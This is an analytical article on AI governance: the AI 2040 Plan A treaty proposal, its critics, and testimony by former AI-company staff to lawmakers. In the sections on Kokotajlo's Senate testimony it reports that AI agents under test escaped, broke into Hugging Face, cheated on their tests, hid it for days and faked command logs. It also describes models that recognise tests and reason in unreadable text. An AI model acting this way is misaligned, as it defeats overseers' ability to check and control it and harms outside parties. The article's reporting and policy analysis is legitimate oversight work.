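3. Inspectors choose records at random and repeat the computation in a facility with no outside connections.
4. If the result does not match the model and code that the operator declared, something is wrong.

Checking a small random sample of records can be enough to catch cheating. If an operator falsifies 1% of its records and inspectors test 500 at random, the chance of missing every false record is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. But this works only if the taps capture everything and nobody can tamper with them.

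The equipment does not fully exist yet, and Alexander thought it would take one to two years to get ready. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* lists the capacity to convert data centres so that they can run models but not train them among the things people still need to build. Without it, each country might have to switch off most of its chips for a while. Governments might need the equipment before 2029, when the scenario's deal begins, because in August the group's median dates for the Automated Coder ranged from 2027 to 2030.

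### The hidden chips

AI 2040 considers a case in which China hides the 1.5% of its chips that inspectors miss and uses them to build a military AI. The covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, and about half of that is used for AI research, so the covert project has about one two-hundredth as much computing power for research as everyone else combined. AI 2040 calculates that the project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

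The calculation matters because the deal has to achieve its purpose within that time. It assumes that computing power drives most progress and that the covert project cannot copy better algorithms from elsewhere. Inspectors might also get better at finding the covert project. The group hopes for AI auditors that can examine private records without revealing them, and for reliable lie detectors, but governments cannot count on either today. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group wrote that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remained substantially uncertain.

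### Public research and many companies

*AI 2040: Plan A* calls for "total research transparency" once training resumes, meaning that every leading AI company has to publish its research, including its algorithms and most of its code. Regulators, rival companies and academics could then examine new training methods and argue for banning any that looked dangerous. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* summarised this benefit in its subtitle, "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that".

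Companies would still keep their models' weights secret. If weights were published, a covert project could use them to start an intelligence explosion, and anyone could remove the training that makes a model refuse to help design a biological weapon. The authors think code and training data are more useful to an auditor anyway, since weights are mostly unreadable. Some readers disagreed. One pointed out that many existing techniques for detecting bad behaviour need only the weights, and an author then conceded that much of the training data would also stay in a restricted database.

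Publication is also meant to prevent a concentration of power. If the leading company's discoveries are public and progress is slow, dozens of companies in several countries can catch up. Companies would have little reason to spend heavily on an algorithm that their competitors could use the next day. AI 2040 describes this weaker incentive as an advantage, because people can switch off or destroy a data centre but can't erase an algorithm once it is widely known.

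But publication also gives any covert project every new algorithm. AI 2040 therefore proposes that progress come mainly from adding computing power, which cheats would find harder to copy. The plan thus involves building enormous numbers of data centres, even though it aims to slow AI down.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

These data centres would make a breakdown of the deal much more dangerous. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the researcher Tom Davidson compared them to wooden structures built beside a fire to study it. If the deal collapsed, a country could devote far more computing power to AI research than it had in 2029, and could immediately use all the published algorithms that regulators had banned. By then, many more companies and countries would have the means to start an intelligence explosion.

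"AI 2040: Plan A" proposes making sure that the chips are destroyed if the deal collapses. China builds its new data centres in Canada, and America builds its own in Mongolia. If the agreement fails, American and Canadian forces move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China destroys its chips to keep them out of American hands. The same happens in reverse in Mongolia. The two host countries receive money, jobs and a share of the new AI economy.

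This gives each side a reason to destroy its own chips, but the plan still depends on each side acting in time, possibly at the start of a war. In the supplement on assumptions, Larsen accepts that expanding data centres is a good idea only if fast growth brings large benefits, verification is reliable and the destruction mechanism works.

One project contributor from Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, preferred to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve. He thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. This approach would leave less to destroy if the deal failed, though better algorithms would make the remaining hidden chips more useful.

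### Slow progress and a very fast economy

Under Plan A, companies keep making AI more capable until it is close to the limit of what people can safely control, then hold it there. AI 2040 favors this over stopping earlier because more capable systems could do more of the work on alignment. Regulators ban the most obviously dangerous methods but otherwise let companies try their own approaches. The group thinks this gives researchers about ten more years to make mistakes and learn from them. Its biggest worry is that a harmful design will get past every safeguard. People hand over control only when they are confident that the AI is aligned.

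Even with AI slowed down, output in the scenario roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours. A footnote in the scenario puts the average person's gain in real wealth over the 2030s at about 200-fold, which would take growth of about 70% a year for ten years.

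The supplements on economics assume that AI and robots can replace almost all human labour, including the labour of making more robots. Most people could then no longer earn a living by working, so they would need another claim on the wealth this creates. Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that under Plan A, governments limit the number of new chips and robots and auction permits for them. The proceeds pay for a citizen's dividend, which by 2035 is worth about $1 million a year to each American.

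### Critics and replies

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objected that the plan builds one disputed assumption on another and then recommends drastic measures based on them. The group replied at length in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, saying that events would obviously not follow the scenario, but that the Normandy landings did not go to plan either and would have been hopeless without one. Alexander also described the plan as a minimum that politicians with other ideas should have to improve on. This is a fair defence of writing a plan down, but it does not make the plan more likely to succeed.

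Much of the disagreement is about what AI will be able to do. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi wrote that anyone who does not expect superintelligence soon should reject the plan and say so. Krier doubted that growth would reach 50% in 2032, because robots would first have to become reliable, legal and well integrated into firms. The group replied that he had not engaged with its economic model. Larsen suspected that Krier did not believe in superintelligence as the authors meant it, but a commenter said that one can believe in it and still expect slower change.

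Politics is the more serious problem. Semafor thought parts of the plan read like a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside greed and self-interest. Kokotajlo told its reporter that he had aimed for careful analysis and hoped more politically skilled people would make it persuasive. A commenter on the group's announcement thought a government frightened enough to make the deal would take over the AI companies instead. Plan A does not propose nationalisation, but it also rules out this response by assuming that America acts wisely.

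The plan's FAQ suggests that the Chinese Communist Party does not yet grasp how important superintelligence is and will change its position when it does. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replied that Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control themselves. The proposed deal would expose sensitive research, restrict military development and weaken the Party. The group answers that the status quo is terrible for China and will look worse as America pulls ahead. That gives China a reason to want some deal, but not necessarily this one, and making cheating harder through inspections would not make the terms attractive.

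*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objected that the countries have no settled procedure for deciding what to allow. Under the scenario, if one country dislikes another's research, "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it". This leaves the hardest negotiations until after the treaty is in force.

Some people who fear AI even more than the authors do criticised open research. One commenter on LessWrong argued that somebody would probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make limits on data centres useless. He wanted AI research treated more like military secrets, with foreign officials present in each country's laboratories. Kokotajlo replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to tougher rules if they had enough political support. Another commenter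 pointed out that even with secrecy, both governments would have the algorithm and could run it on hidden chips. Larsen said the deal did not require full publication and could work with a more limited version.

Krier feared that governments would abuse the powers the plan gives them. The group replied that the president can already block a company's exports or use emergency laws to direct its production, and that publication would let everyone see what regulators were doing. Krier could fairly answer that a power is easier to use once inspectors and monitoring equipment are in place. Alexander argued in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on Astral Codex Ten, that the main effect on ordinary people would be AI chips costing perhaps a few per cent more. Since the price of computing falls about 30% a year, the increase would cancel out a month or two of price declines.

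The economic future in Plan A is also unattractive to anyone who doesn't want most people to depend on a government payment. Krier called the permits "state-administered scarcity rents", and said that capping AI to help it spread was like calling rent control a housing policy. Larsen thought auctioned permits were close to the most libertarian way to limit chips and robots. That defends the method of imposing limits but doesn't address how people without jobs would keep any influence over the governments that pay them.

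Several readers thought the group's response to Krier was unfair. It listed several of his statements as misrepresentations, and one commenter noticed that some were only disagreements. The group did concede that it was unhappy with its proposed tax on AI persuasion, which Krier had called absurd.

### Slowing American companies first

On 28 July, AI company staff published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. The following week, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out what America could do without waiting for China. The authors had spent less than a week on it and called it tentative.

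| Rule for AI companies | Example | Weakness the authors see |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Use all computing power to serve outside customers | Companies could prepare data for later training |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Buys most of its time at lower, less dangerous levels of AI |
| No recent models in AI research | Use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
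| Limit on risk | Less than 1% existential risk a month | Depends on the judgement of outside assessors |

They would introduce these roughly in order, choosing either the second or the third. The second leaves 5% of computing power for making AI more capable. Companies must publish their safety research so that regulators don't have to judge whether it is really about safety. A company that used the computing power set aside for safety research to improve its models would pay the whole cost and give its competitors the results.

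*AI 2040: Plan A* favors the risk limit because it would reward a company for choosing a safer design, not just for going slowly. Its example, which reflects a high estimate of the danger, supposes that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could reduce this to about 40%. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the combined chance would be about 42%. But regulation is supposed to lengthen the takeoff. If it added a year, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 60%, so the limit would have to be closer to 0.6% to keep the total near 40%.

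AI 2040 addresses the objection that China would win if America slowed down. It puts America's lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if America stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and algorithms. America could speed up again if China got too close. A slowdown would also give American companies time to improve their security, and might leave them with a larger lead if it stopped China from stealing their best models. Slowing down alone would give America a year or so of extra time at most, whereas an international deal could give it decades.

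The money at stake is another obstacle to a slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that investors' hopes for AI underpin roughly 40% of the US stock market. The group is confident that companies should slow down sharply by the time they have an Automated Coder. Its members disagree about whether companies should do so now, but all support immediate trials of milder limits.

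### Aschenbrenner's opposite advice

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team until OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers and had earlier annoyed the company by warning its board about poor security. OpenAI denied dismissing him because of his warnings.

Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He estimated that more computing power and better algorithms were each roughly tripling effective compute every year, for a combined increase of about tenfold. In the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, models had gone from the level of a preschooler to that of a clever high-school student. Another jump of that size would take them to the level of an AI researcher, and millions of copies could then do a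 decade's work on algorithms in a year or less.

This closely resembles the story in *AI 2027*. Aschenbrenner also thought companies were unprepared to align such systems, yet he wanted America to win the race. He expected the government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, in something like the Manhattan Project, and urged companies to start guarding their algorithms as national secrets.

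Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo differ mainly on whether a treaty could hold. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of a few months could be decisive, so each side would be too tempted to break out of an agreement and too afraid that the other would do so first. He would offer China a deal only once it was clear that America would win. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think inspectors could leave a cheating country with so few chips that breaking out would take over a decade. If they are wrong about how many chips a country could hide, or if a much more efficient algorithm appears, Aschenbrenner's objection becomes very strong.

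They also disagree about how hard alignment is and whom to trust. Aschenbrenner considered alignment a solvable technical problem and wanted a comfortable lead partly so that America could use some of it to work on safety. The AI Futures Project would use the lead in much the same way if China refused a deal, but expects that the risk would still be very high. Aschenbrenner feared a Chinese victory more than a powerful American project, which he trusted American institutions to restrain. Plan A warns that any single winner would have too much power, so it proposes publishing the algorithms he wants to keep secret.

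Since leaving OpenAI, Aschenbrenner has mainly worked as an investor. He founded Situational Awareness LP, a hedge fund that bets on the growth of AI, with backing from Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year. These returns suggest that he understood the demand for chips and electricity early, but they are not evidence that racing is safer than negotiating. The fund gives him a financial interest in the AI boom, although the chip boom would continue under Plan A too, and *AI 2040: Plan A* predicts that Nvidia would keep making large profits.

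## Testimony to legislators

The proposals in *AI 2040* require government action, as do milder measures that other former OpenAI staff support, such as outside testing of AI models. Several former staff have therefore appealed to legislators. In August 2024, Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote to California's leaders about SB 1047, the state's bill on the most powerful models. Saunders testified in the US Senate the next month. Kokotajlo testified there in September 2026. Five days later he appeared before the New York City Council, as did Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic.

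### Four kinds of statement

A former employee can tell a committee what they saw or did at the company, such as a security fault they noticed, and explain what a test result or an incident means. They can also make forecasts about future AI systems and recommend what the law should say.

Former employees have a clear advantage over other witnesses only when they describe what they saw at the company. Other experts can check their interpretations against the same evidence. Their forecasts deserve as much trust as their methods and track records, and legislators have to judge their requests by what each would do. Saunders testified under oath, which made it riskier for him to lie about what he saw but did not make his predictions more accurate.

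| | Saunders, September 2024 | Kokotajlo, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4 | Very little, since he had left in April 2024 |
| Interpretation | OpenAI's newest model was a step towards biological weapons risk | Misaligned AI is becoming harder to notice |
| Forecast | AGI is plausible in as little as three years | About a 50% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 |
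| Request | Whistleblower protection, outside testing, independent oversight | More transparency, less computing power for AI research |

### Saunders and Toner in the Senate

Saunders testified to the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law on 17 September 2024, seven months after he resigned. Nobody represented OpenAI at the hearing. The other witnesses, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024), were Helen Toner, Margaret Mitchell and David Evan Harris. Mitchell had worked at Google and Harris at Meta.

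Saunders's most useful statement was about security. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he said there were long periods when he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Few outsiders could have known this. The claim is specific enough for OpenAI to check against its records, but nobody else could check it because Saunders gave no dates or technical details. He did not say that anyone had taken a model, and he had no first-hand knowledge of OpenAI's security after February 2024. Aschenbrenner, who was on the same team, had also complained to the board about poor security, which makes it more believable that security was poor in general.

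He also described his time on the Superalignment team, saying, "Ultimately, we had to figure it out as we went along." He added that its leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. The half-dozen people who spoke to *Fortune* about the team's missing computing power had given a similar account.

Saunders also testified about o1, a model OpenAI had announced days before the hearing. He said it was the first to show steps towards biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. This part of his testimony was weaker, because he had left OpenAI seven months earlier and was probably relying on its published tests.

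The model had also gone from failing to qualify for an international computer science competition to winning a gold medal. It had done better than Saunders, who spent years training for the competition in high school. According to OpenAI's announcement, however, the model reached the gold-medal score only when it could submit 10,000 attempts at each problem instead of the usual 50.

This result was the main evidence Saunders gave for saying that AGI, as OpenAI defines it, was plausible "in as little as three years", which would be September 2027. That was the early end of what he considered possible, so he would not strictly be wrong if AGI had not arrived by then. Toner told the same hearing that many people at the top AI companies expected AGI in 10 or 20 years and some in one to three. Some people in the industry therefore already shared Saunders's view, and his three years working at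 OpenAI are little reason to prefer it to the longer estimates.

Saunders asked for legal protection for whistleblowers and a clear point of contact in government. He also wanted the law to require outside testing before and after a model's release, with the results shared. He supported the independent oversight body that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed in a framework drafted before the hearing. The other witnesses wanted much the same. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an attendee's account, identified whistleblower protection and independent oversight as recurring requests.

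"OpenAI will say that they are improving," Saunders told the senators, but he doubted that the company would be ready in time. No company witness was present to answer him on the theft of GPT-4. OpenAI had said in August that its whistleblower policy protected employees who raised issues with any government agency, but that statement did not address whether the security problem existed. The closest thing to a defence was Altman's earlier testimony to the subcommittee, which Hawley read out, that OpenAI tested new systems extensively and brought in outside experts before releasing them.

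Hawley asked Toner whether that was accurate. Toner had never been on OpenAI's staff, but she sat on its non-profit board from 2021 until the crisis of November 2023 while working full-time at Georgetown University. A director knows what executives tell the board, which can differ greatly from what engineers see. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024), Toner replied that Altman's words could accurately describe the company's activities. The important questions to her were how much testing was enough, who decided and what incentives they had.

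Hawley then asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public. Toner said it depended entirely on how fast its research progressed. She said she had serious concerns if OpenAI's most aggressive predictions were right, and was somewhat less worried if they were wrong. The case for regulation can therefore depend heavily on a forecast that no former director or employee can settle.

### The letter on California's SB 1047

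Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of California's legislature on 22 August 2024, after OpenAI publicly opposed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to publish a safety protocol, and would have protected employees who reported dangerous models to the state. Much of *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) responds to OpenAI's reasons for opposing the bill.

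OpenAI preferred federal rules. The two men answered that the federal proposals did not protect whistleblowers and that Congress had said it was unwilling to pass meaningful AI regulation. They dismissed the fear that AI companies would leave California, since the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state. OpenAI, they said, had made the same threat over the European Union's AI Act and had not carried it out. They added that OpenAI had already agreed to most of the bill's requirements in voluntary commitments to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. The bill would mainly have required companies to show that they were keeping these commitments.

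The strength of these policy arguments does not depend on whether the person making them worked at OpenAI. The letter's list of OpenAI's failings draws more on its writers' time there, but it also includes well-known events, such as the Bing chatbot threatening users. They conceded that none of the incidents had caused catastrophic harm, and said this was because nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system.

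One claim on the list was that OpenAI's GPT-4 had reached users in India too early, in "direct violation" of the company's safety procedures. Kokotajlo, who said he had witnessed this himself, told The Markup that Microsoft released an OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India in 2022 without approval (*Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, 2024). Platformer noted that Microsoft denied a version of the claim when it first appeared in June 2024.

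Toner gave the Senate a similar account in September, saying that Microsoft had launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the deployment safety board, which coordinated safety between the two companies. Two people with inside knowledge agree that the launch bypassed the board. But their user figures differ widely, and Toner's account isn't fully independent because she cited public reporting. Both also say that Microsoft launched the model. The letter doesn't mention Microsoft, so a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had broken its own rules.

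Kokotajlo thought SB 1047 would have prevented the launch or led an employee to report it promptly. The claim about reporting is doubtful, because the bill protected reports about models capable of causing critical harm, and according to the letter, no such system existed yet.

There is better evidence that former staff changed SB 1047. A California Assembly committee recommended wider whistleblower protection in June 2024, shortly after the "right to warn" letter and the news about OpenAI's exit agreements. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, told The Markup that she helped add the protections because people in the industry had reported feeling muzzled by punitive non-disclosure agreements. The new wording also addressed the letter's complaint about existing whistleblower law. Bauer-Kahan's stated reason is much stronger evidence than a resemblance between a bill and what a witness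 asked for. Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so the protections never took effect.

### Kokotajlo before Hawley's subcommittee

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Hawley, who by then chaired a Senate homeland security subcommittee, opened an investigation and held a hearing on 30 September. He said Altman had declined an invitation to testify.

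The best factual evidence at the hearing came from Chris Painter, president of METR, whose researchers had investigated the incident. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), he said policymakers needed reliable information about what people had observed AI systems do. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), he testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and around 700 took part in the attack. They had found ways to cheat on their tests and spent days trying to hide it.

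Kokotajlo had left OpenAI more than two years before these events. His five-minute statement, which he published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, consists almost entirely of interpretation, forecasts and requests. For an insider's view, he quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who had written that he barely looked at raw code any more and struggled to engage deeply with the AI's explanations of its work.

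Kokotajlo guessed there was about a 50% chance that companies would automate all of AI research by the end of 2028, which fits his August median for the Superhuman AI Researcher. About a thousand agents attacked Hugging Face, and he expected an automated company to run groups hundreds of times larger. People would then be like a board of directors, relying on AI-written explanations to understand what their company was doing. About six weeks after he spoke to the senators, he moved his median earlier, to 2027.

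He gave three reasons why people will find it harder to notice that an AI is misaligned:

1. **AIs increasingly know when people are testing them.** Their behaviour in tests will soon provide almost no evidence of how they will behave in new situations.
2. **People can follow less of their reasoning.** For several years, researchers could learn a good deal by reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Kokotajlo thought this period was ending.
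3. **AIs are becoming superhuman hackers.** A misaligned AI might go to great lengths to hide evidence of what it had done, and succeed.

The evidence is strongest for the third. METR found faked records of the agents' commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, but described the faking as small in scale. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, supported the second. A senator asked him how far away AI was from communicating in a form that people could not clearly interpret, and he replied, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in text that was not entirely English and that they could not fully understand. This is still very different from the neuralese in *AI 2027*, which has no text to read.

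The Hugging Face attack is weaker evidence for the first reason. Kokotajlo pointed out that the agents apparently had reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests, but that may be because the tests were poor rather than because the agents recognised them. The attack also happened during an evaluation, so being tested did not make the agents behave well.

#### Six days at OpenAI

Kokotajlo's first request was for much more transparency, and his main example was METR's investigation. He said several groups of agents had gone rogue and at least one had seriously compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR could investigate only one incident and had only six days on site. He compared this to investigating a worker's death at Jurassic Park without being able to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs.

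MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) confirms that two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's staff had eleven weeks at Anthropic. At OpenAI, the researchers looked mainly at activity from 7 to 13 July, though agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure after the 13th. Hawley complained that the researchers also could not question the model involved in 95% of the attack activity.

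Hawley wrote to Altman that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. Kokotajlo later told the New York City Council that OpenAI took days to find out. Both could be right if OpenAI noticed the cheating but missed the attack. METR's narrow assessment did not determine when OpenAI became aware of the unauthorised behaviour and did not review the company's own investigation.

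When Hawley began his inquiry, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans called the attack an important moment for AI safety and said the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*.

#### Less computing power for AI research

His second request was to move computing power away from the race to automate AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting this to, for example, 10%. The freed computing power could go to customers, which would lower prices, and to safety research. His suggestion was less strict than the 5% limit in the AI Futures Project's August proposal.

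A cut from 50% to 10% would leave researchers with a fifth of the computing power they would otherwise have. But companies keep adding chips. If a company's total computing power tripled every year, it would take

log 5 / log 3 ≈ 1.5 years

for the smaller share to equal what researchers had before the cut. The rule would still hold them to a fifth of what they could have had, so it would slow them for as long as it lasted, but it wouldn't stop research from speeding up again. Regulators would also have to decide what counted as AI research.

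Kokotajlo proposed testing whether companies had really slowed down by checking whether the trend in progress towards automated research began to bend downwards. Outsiders would find this hard to see, since even METR's later study at Anthropic gave only a wide range and was published with much of its evidence redacted. The second request therefore depends a good deal on the first.

Senators worried mostly about China. Joni Ernst said China would not pause if America did, and Gary Peters thought policymakers were caught "between a rock and a hard place". Ruben Gallego doubted that a government which tightly restricts the internet would let AI agents operate unchecked in its economy. Toner had made a similar argument in 2024, when she called competition with China an all-purpose excuse for not regulating. But even if Gallego is right, China could control AI at home while continuing to race.

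Hawley was more interested in making companies pay for the harm their AI does. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, said new law might help because criminal statutes usually require proof of a person's intent, which is hard to apply to an AI agent. He suggested strict liability, which applies even if a company wasn't careless, when agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Several lawmakers supported more public reporting of incidents, but the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

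### Coxon and the New York City Council

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI. He said both companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. Hawley opened his investigation the same week. An Associated Press article carried by Boston 25 News said lawmakers "appear to be responding" in part to Coxon, but the only senators it quoted on why they were questioning OpenAI cited the Hugging Face attack. Coxon's resignation probably added to the pressure, but there is little evidence that it caused any particular inquiry or bill.

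Coxon testified voluntarily to the New York City Council on 5 October. The council was considering ten AI bills and had called all 51 members to the hearing for the first time since 2022. Kokotajlo appeared remotely under subpoena, as did Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June over a contract with the Pentagon.

Unlike Kokotajlo, Coxon could describe what a leading AI company had been like a month earlier. Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, reported that Coxon had spent the end of his time at Anthropic trying to "automate" himself. Coxon said that AI now wrote most of the code at these companies, "and people do not check it that carefully anymore". This claim about code is the most valuable part of his testimony. It agrees with what Selsam had written about his own habits at OpenAI, and an auditor could check it by looking at how staff review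 code. But it is one person's impression, and he gave the council no figures.

Coxon also said that, on the current path, humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, and that this could end in human extinction. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. Both had worked at leading companies, yet one estimate was above even odds and the other below. Seeing careless code reviews is a reason to worry about errors, but the argument that those errors lead to extinction has many steps, most of which nobody can observe by working at Anthropic.

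Turner also testified that he had sent Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures for the Pentagon deal. He said Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, and that Google signed the deal before the executives had finished evaluating them. This account is easier to verify, because a committee could ask Google about the document, its recipients and the date of the contract.

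The companies' representatives would not estimate the risk. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". According to The Indian Express, Dwyer added that companies should not train a model unless they can make an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control. Logan Graham of Anthropic said his company welcomed "smart regulation" and that state and local governments had a role.

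Dwyer's standard is demanding, and OpenAI's critics can hold the company to it. Kokotajlo testified that nobody can currently meet it. He told the council that the field was more like psychology than engineering, and that a company could easily believe it had solved a problem when it had only applied "some duct tape that will fall off later". The companies and the witnesses therefore disagreed more about whether anyone can show that a powerful model is safe than about how much risk is acceptable. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI sent nobody, despite a subpoena, and the council's speaker, Julie Menin, planned to go to court over it, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*.

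### Whistleblower law since 2024

Former staff have asked for whistleblower protection more consistently than for anything else, and it is the request that legislators have taken furthest.

| Measure | What it offers employees | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | A right to report models capable of critical harm to the state | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Protection for staff who work on the most serious safety risks | Law since September 2025 |
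| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Protection from retaliation for current and former employees and contractors | Pending in November 2026 |
| New York City bill | A share of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law | Under consideration in October 2026 |

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025. It would protect people who report violations of federal law, a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public, or an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse that could let someone steal or hack AI technology. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported that Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November.

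The bill would cover some of the former employees' complaints better than others. Saunders's claim that engineers could have stolen GPT-4 closely matches its definition of a security vulnerability. The bill would also cover more than illegal acts, as the "right to warn" letter had asked. But Kokotajlo resigned because he had lost confidence in how OpenAI would behave around the time of AGI, and an employee with the same worry might struggle to present it as a specific danger. The bill would also do little for employees who want to go to the press, since it mainly covers reports to the authorities.

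California has gone further than Congress, though not as far as SB 1047 would have. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of people it protects. The law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone on a safety team like Saunders's would have a good claim to protection, but an engineer on another team who discovered the same security flaw might not.

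Even broad protection may be hard to use. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) wanted Congress to expand the federal proposals, and described the case of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026. A few weeks earlier, she had objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated to these concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, an accusation she denies. Sayidali and colleagues do not claim to know who is right, but argue that an employee can almost never prove retaliation and that everyone still at the company can see this.

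Several people have credited OpenAI's former staff with these laws. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, says the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements influenced Grassley's bill, SB 53 and a bill in Michigan. This is plausible, because the bills address the problem the dispute exposed and came soon after it. But AIWI campaigns on the issue and doesn't quote the bills' sponsors in support, so its claim is weaker evidence than Bauer-Kahan's explanation of SB 1047. The former employees did get Congress's attention. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Altman about safety at OpenAI, citing a newspaper report of the insiders' warnings. Five senators also wrote to him after former staff complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about the exit agreements.

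The former employees' other requests have made less progress in Washington. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would require outside audits and incident reports but also suspend some state AI laws for three years (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In September, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" the same month. In November, his AI task force discussed standards for reporting incidents, but the administration had announced no mandatory rules. IBTimes UK expected more pressure for such rules from January 2027, when Democrats were due to take control of both chambers of Congress (*Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*).

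## Policy institutes that former staff founded or joined

Several former OpenAI employees asked legislators to require outside testing of AI models. The effect of such a rule depends on who does the testing, what the company has to show them and who pays. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI partly because of its limits on publishing, has worked on these questions since co-founding the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in 2025.

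### Brundage's institute

AVERI formally launched on 15 January 2026, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage described it as a non-profit think tank whose goal is to make third-party auditing of the most capable AI "effective and universal". In a third-party audit, an outside body examines a company's systems or safety claims with agreed access. AVERI runs pilot projects to show what is possible but does not aim to become a regular auditor.

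Brundage, AVERI's executive director, started with six colleagues. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch and wanted $13 million to pay for 14 staff. Its funders include Halcyon Futures, Coefficient Giving, former Y Combinator president Geoff Ralston, and current and former staff of leading AI companies. No donor provides a majority of the money.

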